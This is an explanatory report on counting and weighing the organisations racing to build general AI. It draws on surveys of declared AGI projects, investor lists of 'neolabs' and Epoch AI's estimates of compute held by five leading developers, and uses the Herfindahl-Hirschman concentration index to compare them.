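# How many organisations are racing to build general AI, and what the number tells us

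## What counts as a competitor, and how to measure concentration

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as humans. Companies, start-ups and university groups in many countries say they are trying to build it, and politicians and journalists often describe them as racing. The number of competitors affects how carefully they are likely to work and whether they could agree to slow down, so several researchers have tried to count them.

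The number of competitors differs by a factor of more than twenty across four sources. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum searched public sources for every active AGI project in the world and found 72 (*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, 2020). Kotite and Rosenberg counted more than 40 "neolabs", the press and investor name for research-first AI start-ups whose founders usually come from leading laboratories (*The Rise of NeoLabs*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimated the computing power of five developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Gan modelled a race among three (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026).

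These people were counting different things. Fitzgerald and colleagues wanted a complete list, so they counted a tiny academic group the same as DeepMind. Kotite and Rosenberg, partners at the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, were describing where investors' money had gone since 2024. The neolabs they counted pursue long-term technical breakthroughs, but not necessarily AGI. Epoch AI looked for the developers with the most chips. Gan needed a number of companies for a set of equations and took three from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. Gan labels that number an assumption.

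### Who qualifies

Some of the disagreement comes from how AGI is defined. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define it as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Fitzgerald and colleagues use a much less demanding definition, which covers any AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, even if it isn't especially advanced, and includes a computer emulation of a brain. The four largest projects on their list therefore included two academic brain-research efforts in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, alongside DeepMind and OpenAI. Someone looking for OpenAI's rivals would probably exclude both brain projects.

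The terms developers use have also changed. As Rendall and colleagues note, a few people hold that AGI has already arrived, and some developers now name superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as their goal. The start-up Safe Superintelligence put the word in its name in 2024. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Musk announced a new name for his AI company, SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence". A search of company statements for "AGI" will miss developers that do the same work but no longer use the term.

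A declared project is an organisation or team that publicly says it is working towards AGI, whatever its resources. A team can say this without doing the work. Fitzgerald and colleagues found many projects that professed a focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, and excluded them from their count of 72. Counting declared projects also misses teams that keep their work secret.

A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is at or near the highest capability available at the time. Sources differ on where to draw the line. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, includes firms that train models from scratch or significantly extend somebody else's frontier model, for instance by training it further or adding tools. It excludes the many companies that only deploy others' models. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing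 power is used* (2026) includes the developers with the most computing power, plus those with less that are globally competitive in capability or technical progress, and gives the leading Chinese labs as an example of the second group. Yet all five developers in its data are American, which Epoch AI attributes largely to knowing the American industry better. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to six leading Chinese AI firms. If all six met the rule, the count would rise from five to eleven.

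"Serious competitor" is the hardest of these terms to define. It means an organisation with a realistic chance of reaching AGI first, or of forcing the leaders to change their pace, but the term is vague without a specific test. One possible test is computing power. On Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, all five developers, including the leader, OpenAI, used at least a third as much as OpenAI did, four used at least half as much, and three used at least two thirds. The number of serious competitors is therefore five, four or three, depending on the threshold, and the estimates are uncertain enough that Meta's lab could be above or below the one-half threshold.

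Measuring by computing power would also miss companies that trail the leaders but still affect the pace of the race. A follower with cheap models can take customers from the leaders and push them to release sooner, even if it has no prospect of building general AI first. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, drew about 66 per cent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter's traffic may not resemble the wider market, but the makers of those models still seem relevant to the American companies' plans, even though they own fewer chips.

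### Team, company, parent, alliance or state

An actor is a unit that decides for itself how fast to develop AI, how much to spend on safety and whether to accept a limit. Identifying one takes some work because AI teams sit inside companies, companies belong to larger groups, and those groups trade with one another.

A careless list of competitors compiled from a year of news could count Musk's AI team as three companies, because its name has changed twice. It began as xAI. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). It became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026), and by late October the company's website was using SpaceXSI.

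xAI's merger with SpaceX changed who was making the decisions but not the number of AI developers, since SpaceX had not been a separate rival. Before the deal, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of the computing power it used. Those chips now belong to a parent with other uses for them, and SpaceX has begun renting capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. Counting parent groups instead of AI labs therefore replaces xAI with SpaceX, which is both a competitor of Anthropic and one of its suppliers.

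Google DeepMind raises a similar difficulty. It is a lab within Google, which belongs to Alphabet. Treating Alphabet as the unit could lead someone to wrongly credit DeepMind with all of Google's chips, a large portion of which Google rents to other firms or uses for other things. Treating the lab as the unit gives a better idea of what DeepMind can train this year, but a worse idea of what it could train if Alphabet's management put AGI first, which is what a worried rival would want to know.

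Alliances also make competitors harder to count. Kotite and Rosenberg describe a period when the largest cloud companies had "paired off with their chosen labs", Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. On that view, each pair counts as one competitor. But the pairs overlap. Anthropic gets its chips mainly from Amazon and Google, and it also rents from SpaceX, as Google does. A rule that merged every two firms tied by chip supply would put Google DeepMind, Anthropic and SpaceX's lab in a single bloc, although the three compete for the same customers. That grouping would help show which firms could cut off another's supply, but it would hide most of the rivalry that puts pressure on labs to release models early.

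States are at the top of the scale, and counting them often reduces the number of competitors to two. Rendall and colleagues, who write about international relations, say the parties to a race are "presumably the United States and China". There are decent reasons for this. Organisations in the two countries released 147 of the 164 frontier models that *Artificial Intelligence* tallied for 2025. A government can also impose rules on every company on its territory, which no company can do to its rivals. And much of the fear concerns national power. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first.

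Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not, at least in public, talk or act as though they mean to reach superintelligence before the Americans. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traced the claim that China is racing for superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. If they are right, two is the number of states that could race, not the number that are racing. Counting states also leaves out the competition among American companies, which would continue even if China did nothing. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario, has three dominant AGI companies in the United States alone, in a chapter headed "A Four-Way Race".

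### Weighing competitors by size

Whatever the unit, a bare count treats a giant and a minnow alike. Economists deal with this by measuring concentration, and their usual tool is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one firm has an HHI of 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms has an HHI close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of competitors, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration.

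If five firms each have 20 per cent, each contributes 400, so the HHI is 2,000 and the effective number is 5. If one firm has 60 per cent and the other four have 10 per cent each, the large firm contributes 3,600 and the small ones 100 apiece, so the HHI is 4,000 and the effective number is 2.5. There are still five firms, but the market is as concentrated as one split between two and a half equal firms. The index can also be read as the probability that the same firm holds both of two chips picked at random from the industry, which is about 20 per cent in the equal case and 40 per cent in the unequal one.

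The choice of unit changes the measured concentration. Treating two firms as one raises the HHI by twice the product of their shares. If two of the five equal firms have the same owner and are counted as one, the HHI rises from 2,000 to 2,800 and the effective number of firms falls from 5 to about 3.6.

Real figures vary even more. *Artificial Intelligence* puts the HHI of frontier-model developers in 2025 at around 490, an effective number of about 20. Measured by usage on OpenRouter, the index is near 1,150, equivalent to between eight and nine equal competitors. Both are well below 1,800, above which the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated. Concentration is much higher by country. Chinese organisations released 48 per cent of the year's frontier models and American ones 41 per cent, and those two shares alone give an HHI of about 4,040, an effective number just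 under 2.5. A reader could accurately cite the paper as evidence of either a fragmented industry or a near-duopoly. Counting releases also introduces a bias, because a minor model adds as much to its maker's share as a flagship does.

The index has two weaknesses that matter for AGI in particular. It does not account for time, so two labs with equal computing power get equal weight even if one is a year behind. Squaring the shares also gives small firms almost no weight. If five large developers hold 19.2 per cent each and forty start-ups split the remaining 4 per cent equally, the start-ups together add less than half a point to the index, and the effective number for all 45 firms is 5.4. That is sensible for antitrust purposes, since forty tiny firms do not restrain prices much, but less reassuring if one of them might find a cheaper route to AGI.

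### What a count might reveal

People count AGI developers to judge how strongly rivalry pushes those developers to cut safety work, how hard it would be to reach an agreement, and how likely an actor nobody was watching is to matter. Each purpose needs a different unit of counting and a different cut-off for inclusion.

The competitors that matter for the pressure on safety are the serious ones, those close enough to overtake a company that pauses for another month of testing. The unit to count is usually the company or lab, since it sets the testing schedule. Theorists study this pressure with race models, which describe mathematically how rivals trade safety against the chance of arriving first. Each team chooses how fast or how carefully to work, expecting the others to do the same. The theorist looks for a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own, then varies the number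 of teams.

An agreement needs the consent of everyone who could wreck it, and they may not be the same organisations as the competitors. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of safety controls and audits. Five of them, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, are the companies behind the five labs in Epoch AI's data. The sixth was Nvidia, which matters here mainly because it makes the chips. No Chinese company signed. A treaty between the American and Chinese governments could cover all the companies in both countries with two signatures, provided each government could enforce it at home.

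The long lists are most useful when the concern is an actor nobody has noticed. Rendall and colleagues warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which many parties can each take a risky step alone and the least cautious may settle the outcome for everyone. This risk grows with the number of actors. If, to use an invented figure, each actor independently had a 1 per cent chance of building something catastrophic, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 5 per cent with five actors and about 51 per cent with 72.

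Real projects vary in capability, and many are connected. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that many of the 72 projects shared staff or parent organisations, and that the largest had more than 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. A reckless team of three without computing power may pose no danger, so multiplying a fixed risk per project by the number of projects would overstate the total risk. But the list was also too short, because the researchers relied on openly published information and searched mainly in English. They called their 72 a lower bound.

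## Surveys and lists of declared projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, has surveyed AGI projects at least twice. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 45 active projects in 30 countries. Fitzgerald and colleagues, including Baum, repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries. Surveys before Baum's had described how selected noteworthy systems worked. Baum and his co-authors wanted to identify every project, partly because anyone drafting a policy on AGI would need to know which countries it had to cover.

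### How the researchers chose projects

To find candidates in 2020, the researchers started from the 2017 list and their own knowledge, then went through eleven older surveys and everything the field's journal and conference had published since 2017. They ran keyword searches on Google, Google Scholar and LinkedIn. They also used three sources that Baum had not used: suggestions from readers of the first survey, the company database Crunchbase, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

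A project qualified if it had worked towards AGI at some point between 2018 and 2020. It could describe its own work as AGI, or be building something that people regard as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. It counted as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in those three years, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website, even if the sign showed no progress. A team that disbanded in 2019 still counted for 2020. The total of 72 therefore covers all three years, and the number of projects active on any given day was probably a little lower.

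The researchers applied a stricter rule to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. They left out teams that did only deep learning unless those teams explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many to examine one by one, and including them all would have shown only that "there is a lot of active deep learning work". The rule was a reasonable way to keep the job manageable, but it made inclusion depend on a public declaration for teams using the technique behind today's leading models.

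Fitzgerald and colleagues left 39 projects out of their count and listed them separately because they offered little more than a declaration. Most were small companies or hobby projects on Crunchbase and GitHub. One was a program that plays checkers, and another was a Python library for handling dates and times that its author had tagged as AGI. The researchers suspect that some owners used the term to attract attention. Including all 39 would have raised the total from 72 to 111.

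For each of the 72, they recorded seven attributes.

| Attribute | Result in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Type of institution | 39 private companies, 15 academic, 6 public companies, 6 nonprofits, 3 government, 7 with no institution (four projects count twice) |
| Open-source code | 33 published some, 5 offered it on request, 34 did neither |
| Military connections | 9 had them, 2 had none, 61 unclear |
| Lead country | 32 in the United States, 5 in China, 4 in Britain, the rest scattered |
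| Stated goal | 38 to benefit humanity, 26 to advance knowledge, 3 to make a profit, 11 mentions of other goals, 18 unclear (some gave several) |
| Engagement with safety | 18 active, 12 moderate, 4 dismissive, 38 unclear |
| Size | 30 small, 23 small to medium, 13 medium, 2 medium to large, 4 large |

"Small" meant roughly five full-time staff or fewer, and "large" meant about fifty or more. About three quarters of the projects had no more than about fifteen people each, which put them in the two smallest groups. The smallest were side projects that took up less than one person's working week.

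The table also shows that stated aims reveal little about motive. For-profit companies ran 45 of the projects, but only three said they wanted to make a profit. The researchers recorded only what each team said, and they warned that profit was probably a more common goal than the count suggests. Similarly, some of the 38 projects with no known position on safety may have worked on it privately.

### Growth that came from searching harder

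Counted the same way in both years, the number of projects grew by two, or 3 per cent, between 2017 and 2020. The two published totals show growth of 60 per cent, but almost all of that difference comes from the wider search Fitzgerald and colleagues used. When they applied it to 2017, they found 70 active projects in 36 countries. By 2020, 13 of those had stopped, 57 were still active and 15 new ones had appeared, for a total of 72.

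Crunchbase, GitHub and readers' suggestions, which were new sources in 2020, supplied 26 of the 72 projects found that year. Baum's original sources alone would therefore have yielded 46, one more than he found in 2017.

On these figures, the first survey missed 25 of 70 projects, or 36 per cent. Six of the 25 had no public presence in 2017, so Baum could not have found them. Excluding those six, the survey missed 19 of 64, or 30 per cent.

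The true share may be higher, because a search in 2020 would find active projects more easily than ones that had already ended. By then, 12 of the 45 projects Baum found had ended, compared with only one of the 25 that the later search added. If the missed projects had ended at the same rate as the ones Baum found, there would have been about 33 of them, and Baum would have missed about 42 per cent of the total. Fitzgerald and colleagues doubt that many disappeared without trace, since Crunchbase and GitHub profiles usually stay online after a project ends. The first survey probably missed between three and four projects in ten.

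Nearly all the projects missing from Baum's 2017 list were small, and only one, a company called Graphen, was medium-sized. The list was therefore close to complete for someone worried about a large laboratory pulling ahead.

The wider search also changed the apparent makeup of the field. Baum's 45 projects included 20 in universities and 11 in private companies, while the revised list for the same year had 21 and 32. The revised list had more companies because the first search relied on academic journals and the later one added a company database. The field itself also changed somewhat, with 15 university projects and 39 private company projects by 2020, but this shift was much smaller than the one caused by the wider search.

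### What became of the four largest

The survey is now old enough to test by following its four largest projects: the two brain-research efforts, DeepMind and OpenAI.

European Union funding for the Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, and Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. Both projects produced neuroscience research, but neither became a contender to build AGI. Listing them separately may also overstate how independent they were, since the neuroscientist Henry Markram started both and they shared a research strategy.

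The other two became leaders. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups, and the combined lab is one of the five developers in Epoch AI's data on computing power. OpenAI, which the survey described as a nonprofit, released ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI's revenue grew from nothing to more than $10 billion over the next three years, according to Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns*, a critical look at AI labs without products.

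Of the other three developers in Epoch AI's data, Meta, then called Facebook, was on the 2020 list through its research group's CommAI project, which the researchers ranked no higher than medium-sized. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk and his co-founders started xAI in 2023, the same year the Chinese developer DeepSeek began. So the 2020 list, though nearly complete for large projects at the time, lacked two of the five American leaders of 2025 because neither existed yet.

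The organisations that existed but did not qualify are more awkward for the method. The researchers excluded Google Brain as "not sufficiently focused on AGI", although Google Brain staff had helped to write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the neural-network design on which OpenAI based its work. The researchers also looked carefully for AGI projects at seven large technology companies, including Amazon and Alibaba, and found none. Alibaba went on to build Qwen, a family of open-weight models. People have downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times, according to *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (roughly, "A hundred days after leaving the tech giants, they became unicorns"), a 2026 article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu.

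Four large projects are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the brain projects are weaker evidence about declared aims than they first appear. They were on the list mainly because the researchers counted brain simulation as a type of AGI. One of the Human Brain Project's stated goals was to spare animals from experiments. OpenAI and DeepMind had declared that they were pursuing AGI when few large organisations would, and both were serious. A declared aim was decent evidence of a serious attempt if the project had fifty or more staff, and weak evidence otherwise. A company with enough people and money could later decide to pursue AGI, so the absence of a declaration was a poor reason to rule it out.

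Individual researchers may also have an aim that their employer does not share. According to the survey's notes on Salesforce, one of the seven companies, its chief scientist, Richard Socher, reportedly aspired to build AGI. The survey's researchers found no AGI work there and left the company out. Socher now leads a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence.

### The neolab lists

Socher's company is what investors call a neolab. People who compile lists of neolabs mostly consider where the founders used to work and how much money they have raised, and treat a declared aim as secondary.

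The longest list, by Kotite and Rosenberg at Radical Ventures, has more than 40 neolabs, which raised $40 billion in about three years. Their rule for inclusion is loose, because founders only "typically" come from leading companies or universities. They attribute only $15 billion of the total to neolabs pursuing general intelligence, so "40 neolabs with $40 billion" is a poor measure of the race to AGI because much of that money is meant for something else.

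Etzioni uses a stricter rule, listing only labs that are valued above $1 billion and have no product on general sale. The 12 labs on his list had raised about $30 billion, at a combined valuation of about $127 billion. More than half of the money, $16.2 billion, went to Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded. Measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of money raised, the effective number of labs is about three. Prometheus had raised more than the $15 billion that Radical Ventures assigns to all the neolabs pursuing general intelligence, so Kotite and Rosenberg must have put it in another category or calculated the total before its latest funding.

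Huxiu published a list from the start-up data firm IT Juzi that used a different rule. It counted companies that had reached a valuation of $1 billion within six months of their founding. By early September 2026 there were at least nine. They include a maker of robotic hands, the only one of the nine making a profit, and Atoms, which was formed from a delivery-kitchen business and an autonomous mining-vehicle firm. Only two companies, AMI Labs and Recursive Superintelligence, are on both this list and Etzioni's.

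Journalists have been vaguer. In January 2026, Kate Clark of the Wall Street Journal, citing researchers and investors, put the number "in the dozens". *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors* (Low, 2026) reprinted her report.

Some of the people counting projects have a stake in the result. Kotite and Rosenberg's article gives World Labs, Decart and Inherent as examples of promising approaches. Radical Ventures has invested in all three, and the article ends by inviting founders to get in touch. The figures may still be right, but they are worth checking against press reports and information from the companies.

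The sources mostly agree on the figures for the best-known labs. Clark's report and Etzioni's table both say that Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. For Reflection AI, Clark gives a single round of $2 billion and Etzioni a total of $2.1 billion. Etzioni and Huxiu agree on how much AMI Labs raised, but not quite on what its valuation means. Huxiu values the company at $3.5 billion before the new investment, which would make it about $4.5 billion afterwards. Huxiu's figure of $4.65 billion for Recursive Superintelligence already includes the new investment. Etzioni's table lists the $3.5 billion and $4.65 billion in the same column, which makes the two companies look further apart in value than they are.

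The largest recent arrival is Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded with three colleagues in August 2026. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that it had raised $1.2 billion in a round led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures. A Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg on 2 December 2026 gives the same figure.

| Lab | Leading founder and earlier post | Raised | What it is working on | Source |
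|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | $3 billion | Safe superintelligence | Low, Etzioni |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, OpenAI | $2 billion | Tinker, a tool for adapting models | Etzioni |
| Reflection AI | Laskin and Antonoglou, DeepMind | $2.1 billion | An open-source model | Low, Etzioni |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Meta | $1.03 billion | World models, which predict how an environment will change | Etzioni, Huxiu |
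| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, DeepMind | $1.1 billion | Agents that learn by trial and error | Etzioni, Radical Ventures |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Google | $1.2 billion | AI for machine learning, science and engineering | Dean, BNN Bloomberg |
| Yuyong Technology (语用科技) | Lin Junyang, Alibaba | $220 million | Digital and physical agents | Huxiu |
| Naive.ai | Dai Jifeng, Tsinghua University | Over $500 million | Further training of open models, and agents | Huxiu |

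The figures for the two Chinese companies are less certain than the rest, since they come from Huxiu alone.

### Which of them are trying to build AGI

Only Safe Superintelligence defines itself entirely by this aim. At its launch, Sutskever said it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". AMI Labs says it will spend its first year on research alone and expects to have fairly general intelligent systems within three to five years, according to Huxiu. Lin's company has no product yet. Its website has four headings, which cover digital agents, physical agents, frontier research and real products.

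Discovery Loop is harder to classify. Dean does not mention AGI. He says that the company wants to solve important problems in machine learning, science and engineering, and that it has run more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops", in which AI agents work on its models and infrastructure. People expect self-improving software to be one route to AGI or something beyond it. Discovery Loop would probably not qualify under the 2020 survey's rules for deep learning, because it has not declared AGI as a goal, but it probably would under a rule based on the work itself. With 43 staff, it would fall just short of the survey's "large" class.

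People who used to work at a frontier lab are not necessarily still trying to build AGI. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, left in August 2025 and has since raised $1.1 billion for River AI, which helps businesses adapt open-weight models. Zhang Fan, former chief operating officer of the Chinese developer Zhipu, now runs Yoolee AI, which builds agents for particular industries. "We don't necessarily need an absolute all-rounder," he told Shen (2026), in *Will a new focus help Chinese AI labs challenge Thinking Machines Lab?* Both men have the sort of record that puts a company on a neolab list, but neither company seems to be racing to build AGI.

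### What the money is evidence of

Investors rely on founders' records because most of these companies have no revenue, no customers and nothing on sale. Huxiu says due diligence can amount to skimming a CV, which is partly why a funding round can close within a month or two. Four of Etzioni's twelve labs have former DeepMind staff at their core and two have former OpenAI staff, and about four fifths of the founders hold doctorates. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion, although the journalist Derek Thompson reported that one investor had called one of its pitches "the most absurd pitch meeting" because Murati could not answer any questions about what she was building.

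Investors have backed AI labs without products before. OpenAI went seven years without a consumer product, and Anthropic had none in 2022. Radical Ventures calls the two companies "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier. The lack of a product is therefore no reason to leave a lab off a list.

But investors may value a lab highly even if they expect it to fail. Etzioni points out that early investors aim for ten times their money and that most of the twelve labs will probably return nothing. If only one succeeds, it has to be worth about $1.3 trillion to make up for the others. An investor who gave a lab a 0.4 per cent chance of reaching that value, and otherwise expected to lose everything, could justify a valuation of about $5 billion, roughly what Ineffable Intelligence was worth on paper. Few people would call that chance "realistic", so a valuation of several billion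 dollars does not by itself make a lab a serious competitor.

The twelve valuations are also not independent opinions, because many of the labs share investors. Nvidia has invested in nine of the labs. Alphabet, its subsidiary Google or its investment funds have stakes in five, and Alphabet has also invested in Discovery Loop, so the owner of Google DeepMind is a shareholder in several of DeepMind's possible rivals. Biotechnology investors often release money in stages as a drug passes its tests, so outsiders can learn something from each payment. Neolab investors tend to provide a large sum at the start, so outsiders can learn little from the funding record about whether the research is working.

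A start-up also loses the benefit of a founder's record if that founder leaves. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, to Meta in October 2025 and two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI in January 2026. Sometimes the whole team leaves. Inflection AI, an earlier start-up with famous founders, raised $1.5 billion before Microsoft hired its staff and licensed its technology in 2024. The company still existed but was no longer much of a competitor. Radical Ventures considers absorption by a larger company the most likely outcome for a neolab, ahead of joining the frontier or closing down.

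New neolabs keep appearing. Dina (2026) reports in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* that two Stanford professors, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, launched Noeri in November 2026 with $110 million to work on self-improving AI. Any list of neolabs goes out of date within months. The wider-search problem of 2020 also applies to these lists, so a longer list next year could mean that there are more labs or just that more people are compiling lists.

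By Radical Ventures' count, the frontier labs have raised nearly $400 billion in total, about ten times as much as all the neolabs and more than 25 times as much as the neolabs pursuing general intelligence. Well over half of a neolab's spending typically goes on computing power. Kotite and Rosenberg think that guaranteed access to chips over several years is now harder to get than capital, and that a lab that secures it could outpace a richer one that hasn't.

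## Who owns and uses the computing power

Any company can say it is building AGI, so researchers often judge how serious a developer is by its computing power, or "compute". Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and serving it to customers takes many more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That is more than the $40 billion that all the neolabs in Radical Ventures' count had together raised in about three years.

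Compute is also hard to fake, because data centres show up in satellite images and chipmakers report their sales to shareholders. OpenAI's chips needed about 1.9 gigawatts of electricity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI equates to the demand of roughly 1.5 million American homes.

People use "compute" for three different quantities:

- the chips a company owns;
- the chips it uses, owned or rented, for research, training and inference (running finished models for customers);
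- the number of arithmetic operations that went into training one model.

Organisations rank differently by chips owned, chips used and largest training run. Microsoft and Amazon own some of the world's largest fleets of AI chips, but neither has a lab among the five developers in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI owns very few chips but probably used the most of the five. Musk's lab, which Epoch AI calls SpaceXAI, used the fewest, yet Epoch AI lists the training run for its Grok 4 model as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

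A single training run can use a small share of a developer's computing capacity. If its chips ran at a third of their rated speed, SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would have needed about two weeks to perform as many operations as training Grok 4 took. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and R&D. In 2024, it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than the final training of models.

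### How Epoch AI estimates use

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip with a rated speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A chip with twice that speed counts as two. Google's seventh-generation TPU, a chip it designed for its own data centres, counts as about 2.3. Actual performance depends on the task, so two sets of chips with the same total may not be equally useful.

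Developers rarely disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates the number from power capacity, spending and company reports. It gives each uncertain input a range, then repeatedly picks a random value from every range and calculates the number of chips, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The median result is the central estimate, and the middle 90 per cent of results form the interval. The intervals are partly guesswork because the input ranges are.

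OpenAI is the easiest case because it has published its power capacity. Epoch AI allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way, and for a 10 per cent chance that the figure includes cooling and other overheads. It converts the power into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded, allowing about six weeks to six months for installation. The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 gives 1.64 million. Neither figure is likely to include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise the total by up to about 25 per cent. OpenAI couldn't move those chips to research, so leaving them out seems reasonable.

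Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers the memo potentially biased and uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do roughly a quarter less computing per watt than Anthropic's other chips. The resulting estimate is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, including about 470,000 at an Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic probably has largely to itself.

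Anthropic's spending suggests a lower number. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, or 42 per cent of OpenAI's bill, but the memo puts its power at about three quarters of OpenAI's. If it had 42 per cent of OpenAI's chips, the total would be about 730,000, below Epoch AI's interval. Epoch AI suggests Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip.

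Computing power is even harder to estimate for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, because their parent companies do not publish how they divide their chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI thinks 3.4 million of them were installed and running. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's work took 35 per cent of the cloud half, mostly to run Gemini models for businesses, and 57 per cent of the other half. That gives DeepMind 46 per cent of Google's running compute, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents, but its share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

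Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running, and it used many of them to select posts and advertisements for its social networks. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab had about half, with a range of 33 to 80 per cent that it calls "vibe-sy", and adds about 90,000 H100-equivalents for chips that Meta may have rented.

The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, two data centres near Memphis that SpaceX has described in company filings. The main unknown is whether part of an expansion was running by the end of December. Epoch AI's launch announcement gives 615,000 H100-equivalents, while its documentation gives 635,000. The table uses the announcement's figures for 2025 and adds the less certain estimates for a year earlier.

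| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90 per cent interval, 2025 | Share of the five, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

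### How concentrated the five are

For the five shares in 2025, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of the squared shares) is:

809 + 668 + 377 + 264 + 101 = 2,219

That gives an effective number of 4.5. Using 635,000 for SpaceXAI lowers the index by only 8 points.

The intervals allow a wider range, from an index of about 2,060 (an effective number of 4.9) to one of about 2,810 (an effective number of 3.6). The index would be lowest if the five were as close to equal as the intervals permit, and highest if DeepMind were at the top of its interval and the other four at the bottom of theirs. Either extreme would require several estimates to be wrong in particular directions at once, so the true figure is probably nearer the middle. The order of the leaders is less certain, because DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

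The same calculation for the end of 2024 gives an index of about 2,195 and an effective number of 4.6. The five developers' combined compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, but on the central estimates it became hardly any more concentrated among them.

These figures cover only the computing power the labs had, and their parent companies could have given them more. If Google and Meta had moved every running chip they owned to their AI labs, the effective number would have fallen to about 3.9. It would have fallen further if Google had also taken back the chips it rents to Anthropic.

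The calculation also covers only five developers, and the most obvious omission is the Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is about a million H100-equivalents, roughly what Meta's lab alone used. Counting these chips as a single sixth competitor's would raise the effective number from 4.5 to 5.4, and splitting them equally among six Chinese labs would raise it to 6.0. Both figures assume that the chips are used only for frontier AI work.

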